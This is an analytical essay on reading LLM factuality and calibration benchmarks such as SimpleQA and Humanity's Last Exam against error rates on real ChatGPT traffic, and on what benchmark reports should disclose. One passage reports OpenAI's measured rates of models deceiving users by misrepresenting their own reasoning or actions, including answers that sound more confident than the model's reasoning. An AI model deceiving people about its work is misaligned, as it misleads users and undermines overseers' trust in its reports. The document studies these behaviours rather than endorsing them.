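A reader can also conclude that a model fails on a certain kind of question, if that kind is defined without looking at the failures. TruthfulQA supports this conclusion for popular misconceptions, because models did badly on its unfiltered questions too. Lin and colleagues take poor performance as a sign that a model lacks robustness, but they don't take strong performance as a sign that it will be truthful in a specialised field. A low score on SimpleQA's awards questions is weaker evidence. The filter removed many of the easier ones, so the score doesn't show how the model does on questions about awards in general.

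Progress on a fixed set of questions is real for that set, but it needs careful interpretation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the small reasoning model o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly without web access, while its successor answered only 26% wrongly. The share of right answers also fell, from 24% to 22%. Errors fell because the successor declined about half the questions, not because it had greater factual knowledge. This is a large improvement for users, but a table of accuracy alone would show it as a small decline.

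OpenAI measured a rise in wrong SimpleQA answers from 49% to 52% between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the 3-point difference is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't show that users encountered more errors in October.

### A calibration error is not an error rate

A calibration error of 80% does not mean that a model is wrong 80% of the time. On the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard, two models each get about 54% of the questions wrong, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%.

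Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the general argument. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and give two extreme cases to show that calibration error doesn't measure how often a model produces one:

- A model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, but its calibration error is zero.
- A model that always answers correctly and always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, but its calibration error is 100%.

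The second model is 100 points underconfident. ECE and RMS error both ignore the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a reader who sees only the calibration error can't distinguish this model from one that is always certain and always wrong.

The first models tested on the exam differed from both cases because they had low accuracy and high confidence. Their high calibration error did accompany many confident falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the two may be loosely related, but their argument rules out treating calibration error as a measure of how many confident falsehoods a model produces.

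The exam gives no credit for "I don't know". Models are prompted for an answer and a confidence level on every question, whereas a deployed chatbot can decline, hedge or ask what the user meant. Some of the wrong answers that contribute to the calibration error measured on the exam might therefore never have reached a user.

### Why a stated 90% does not mean 10%

Subtracting a benchmark's published calibration error from a model's stated confidence doesn't give the model's accuracy on other questions, because the benchmark's filter removed many of the questions on which that confidence was justified. On the benchmark's own questions, a model that states about 90% throughout and has a calibration error of 80 points is right roughly 10% of the time. In an earlier example, answers that a calibrated model gave with 90% confidence were correct 47% of the time on the kept questions but 90% of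 the time on the whole pool. Someone with an ordinary question has no reason to think it came through such a filter.

The published errors don't give an error rate for ordinary questions either. Lin and colleagues warn that TruthfulQA "may over- or underestimate truthfulness for a deployed system". It could underestimate truthfulness because its questions were chosen to expose a weakness. It could overestimate truthfulness because it leaves out long texts, such as news articles, and extended chats with a user who is trying to mislead the model. A model may be less truthful in those settings than on short questions.

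### Error rates on ChatGPT prompts

To measure factual errors in something closer to typical use, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for errors in the answers. OpenAI names writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses, so these conversations are very different from quiz questions.

A chart from the system card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results for four models. The last column adds the share of SimpleQA questions that each model answered wrongly:

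| Model | ChatGPT prompts: wrong claims | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major error | SimpleQA: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| o3, the earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

The rates of wrong answers on SimpleQA are about four to nine times the rates of wrong claims on the ChatGPT prompts, so no single factor converts one into the other. GPT-5's reasoning model gave 13% fewer wrong answers than o3 on SimpleQA but made 65% fewer wrong claims on the ChatGPT prompts. The ranking also changes, since GPT-5's fast model did slightly worse than o3 on SimpleQA and clearly better on the prompts.

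The columns differ in the number of claims per response as well as in the questions. A SimpleQA answer makes one claim, while GPT-5's reasoning model made about 7.5 per ChatGPT response. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, 29% of the responses would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors were minor or were concentrated in a few responses.

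The models could also search the web when answering the ChatGPT prompts, but not when answering SimpleQA. On requests for biographies, o3 got 24.2% of its claims wrong without search, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and 5.7% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. For GPT-5's reasoning model, the rates were 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it.

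OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 12.0% of the model's answers to ChatGPT queries contained an error without search, and 6.1% with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same model got 65.5% of the questions wrong without tools and 54.5% wrong with search and a programming tool. Search access therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap in error rates between the exam and ordinary queries, and most of the gap comes from the questions. OpenAI ran these tests at the highest reasoning effort, which many users don't get.

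Grading is the weakest part of the ChatGPT measurements because conversations, unlike SimpleQA questions, have no fixed answer key. When people independently judged the claims that the grading model had extracted from GPT-5's responses, they agreed with its judgments 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to identify more of the real errors than the people did.

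Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%. If a grader caught every error but also wrongly flagged 3% of the correct claims, a measured error rate of 4.5% would mean a true rate of about 1.5%. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than each model's measured rate, as long as the grader judges all the models in the same way.

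OpenAI repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2 and broke the results down by subject in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). With browsing, fewer than 1% of the model's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. This is consistent with the 6.1% of answers that contained an error. At seven claims per answer and a 1% error rate per claim, about 7% of answers would contain at least one error.

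### From ordinary prompts to flagged errors

For its 2026 cards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on harder material, using conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. In effect, a conversation was included only if a user had noticed a mistake.

Such a set of conversations leaves out the errors that nobody noticed, which may do the most harm. It is otherwise much like an adversarially collected benchmark. OpenAI warns that it expects the error rates on these conversations to be much higher than the true rates in production, and such a benchmark needs the same warning.

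OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds a set of fact-heavy conversations and a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. It similarly warns that the results don't reflect how common errors are in production.

The measured improvement on the flagged conversations also depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The new model made more claims per response, so it had more chances to get something wrong.

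One pair of OpenAI's measurements compares selected and ordinary traffic directly. It concerns deception, which OpenAI defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The company measured it on real traffic and on prompts resembling those that had led earlier models to deceive. OpenAI reports these rates:

| Model | Ordinary traffic | Selected prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
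| GPT-5.1, reasoning model | 7.7% | 11.8% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning model | 1.6% | 5.4% | 3.4 |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, deception fell by about half on the selected prompts and by about four fifths on ordinary traffic. A conversion factor calculated from GPT-5.1 would therefore have given an estimate of 3.5% for GPT-5.2 on ordinary traffic, more than twice the measured rate. A factor that converts a benchmark's error rate into one for typical use is likely to go out of date just as quickly.

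### Whether anyone has measured calibration on ordinary traffic

These OpenAI factuality tests measure the share of claims or responses that are wrong, and none of them measures calibration. To find out whether a model is overconfident, a researcher would also need the model's confidence in each claim, which the tests don't report.

The deception measurement comes closest to measuring overconfidence in typical use. One of its categories is a final answer that sounds more confident than the model's own reasoning, but OpenAI reports only the total for all categories. Even a separate figure would miss the most common form of overconfidence, in which the model is wrong but equally certain in its reasoning and its answer, because the monitor would find no mismatch to flag.

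A model with a low error rate can still be miscalibrated. If it is wrong on 5% of its claims, it is calibrated when its confidence averages 95% and matches the share of correct claims at each confidence level. If it states every claim as certain, it is overconfident by 5 points, which is the maximum because mean confidence can't exceed 100%. Low error rates on ordinary prompts therefore limit how overconfident a model can be on those prompts on average, a limit the benchmark figures can't provide.

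Deployed models may also not be well calibrated, for reasons unrelated to how questions are filtered. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Question selection can't explain this change, because it came from training.

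A company could measure calibration on its own traffic with existing methods. It already splits responses into claims, so it could ask the model how likely each claim is to be right. It could also estimate the model's confidence by counting how often each claim recurs when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

### A few hard questions among many easy ones

Suppose 2% of a user's questions resemble those in a filtered benchmark, and the model is 60 points overconfident on them. On the other 98% it is 1 point overconfident. Its average overconfidence is then

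$$0.02 \times 60 + 0.98 \times 1 = 2.18 \text{ points.}$$

If the same mixture holds among the answers the model gives with 90% confidence, about 88% of them are right, and the user would hardly notice the gap of about two points.

Out of 1,000 questions, the 20 hard ones produce 12 more wrong answers than the model's confidence implies, and the other 980 produce about 10 more. So 2% of the questions account for more than half of these extra errors. The hard questions may also matter most, since a person who asks for recipes all year and once asks about a drug interaction cares much more about the medical answer. If an extra error on a hard question does ten times as much harm as one on an easy question, the 2% account for 92% of the harm.

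The benchmark provides only one of the three numbers in this calculation, the 60 points. The share of hard questions and the overconfidence on the rest have to come from data on typical use. The average overconfidence would be 1.3 points if 0.5% of questions were hard, and 6.9 points if 10% were.

The model may not be 60 points overconfident even on user questions that look like the benchmark's, because those questions have not necessarily passed the filter. Suppose the question writers kept half of their candidate questions, and the model is 60 points overconfident on that half and calibrated on the half they discarded. If these user questions resemble the full set of candidates, the model is 30 points overconfident on them, and the average over all of the user's questions falls to about 1.6 points.

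### Why typical use could be worse than ordinary tests suggest

An unfiltered test set can also make a model look better than it is in use. People have little reason to ask a chatbot what they already know or could quickly find, so their questions may lean towards obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues say that large models rarely err on facts that appear often in their training data, such as Einstein's birthday. They also prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model that has only been pretrained should get at least about as large a share wrong as the share that appears only once in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should give false dates for at least about a fifth. Despite its filtering, SimpleQA would catch errors like these that a test sampling well-known people would miss.

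Users also ask questions that have no good answer. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam leave such questions out, so neither measures how a model handles a false premise or missing information. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing necessary details. It reports that the model abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

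In a harsher test, OpenAI asked models about scientific charts but removed the images. It reported that GPT-5.2's reasoning model answered anyway 54% of the time, and 89% of the time when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.1's rate was 34% in both conditions, although it was less accurate than GPT-5.2 on ordinary prompts. Developers who build products on a model often require a strict format, so this failure may be more common in their software than in a chat window.

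Readers can be overconfident in a long answer even when the model is calibrated on every claim in it. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole answer is free of errors is only about 60%, so a reader who is 95% confident in the whole answer is overconfident by about 35 percentage points.

OpenAI notes that ChatGPT browses by default but that many queries from developers' software are answered without browsing. Error rates measured with browsing are too low for those queries.

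### What a benchmark report should disclose

A reader can't correct for a filter without knowing what it was. A benchmark report should state the exact retention rule, including how it treats refusals and lucky guesses. It should also list the filter models, with their versions, prompts and number of attempts per model. The report should mark which evaluated models were used in the filtering, since the selection usually lowers their scores the most.

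The number of separate questions the filter rejected, not just the number of attempts, is as important as the number it kept. If the writers saw the models' answers as they worked, the report should describe that too, because the rejected questions then don't show what the writers would have asked without the models.

The most useful addition would be a random sample of the candidates, drawn before the filter and checked by the same reviewers. If that is too late, the makers can still keep a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 candidates, and the makers also save 80 of the 800 rejects at random. They then test a model on both groups:

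| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kept | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 80 rejects, standing in for 800 | 85% | 90% | −5 points |
| All 1,000 candidates, estimated | 84% | 78% | 6 points |

Each saved reject counts ten times in the last row. The published benchmark would show 50 points of overconfidence, but with the extra 80 questions included, the model is only about 6 points overconfident on everything the writers produced. A sample of 80 gives the accuracy on the rejects only to within about 7 points either way, so a larger sample would be better. The model must answer both groups again, because its original answers determined which questions were rejected.

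This sample represents the candidate questions the writers came up with, not the questions people ask a chatbot. A developer who wants to make claims about typical use needs a second sample drawn from real conversations, with users' personal details removed.

A report of calibration error should always include accuracy and mean confidence. It should also give the formula, the bins, the rule for responses without a stated confidence, and an estimate of the share of answer keys that are wrong.

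Kalai and colleagues propose a way to test whether a model acts on its confidence, which matters more to most users than whether it can state a percentage. The prompt names a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model should answer only when it has better than a nine in ten chance of being right. A report that gave the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals at several targets would show whether the model holds back when it should. The filter would still affect those shares, so the makers should report them for the random sample as well.
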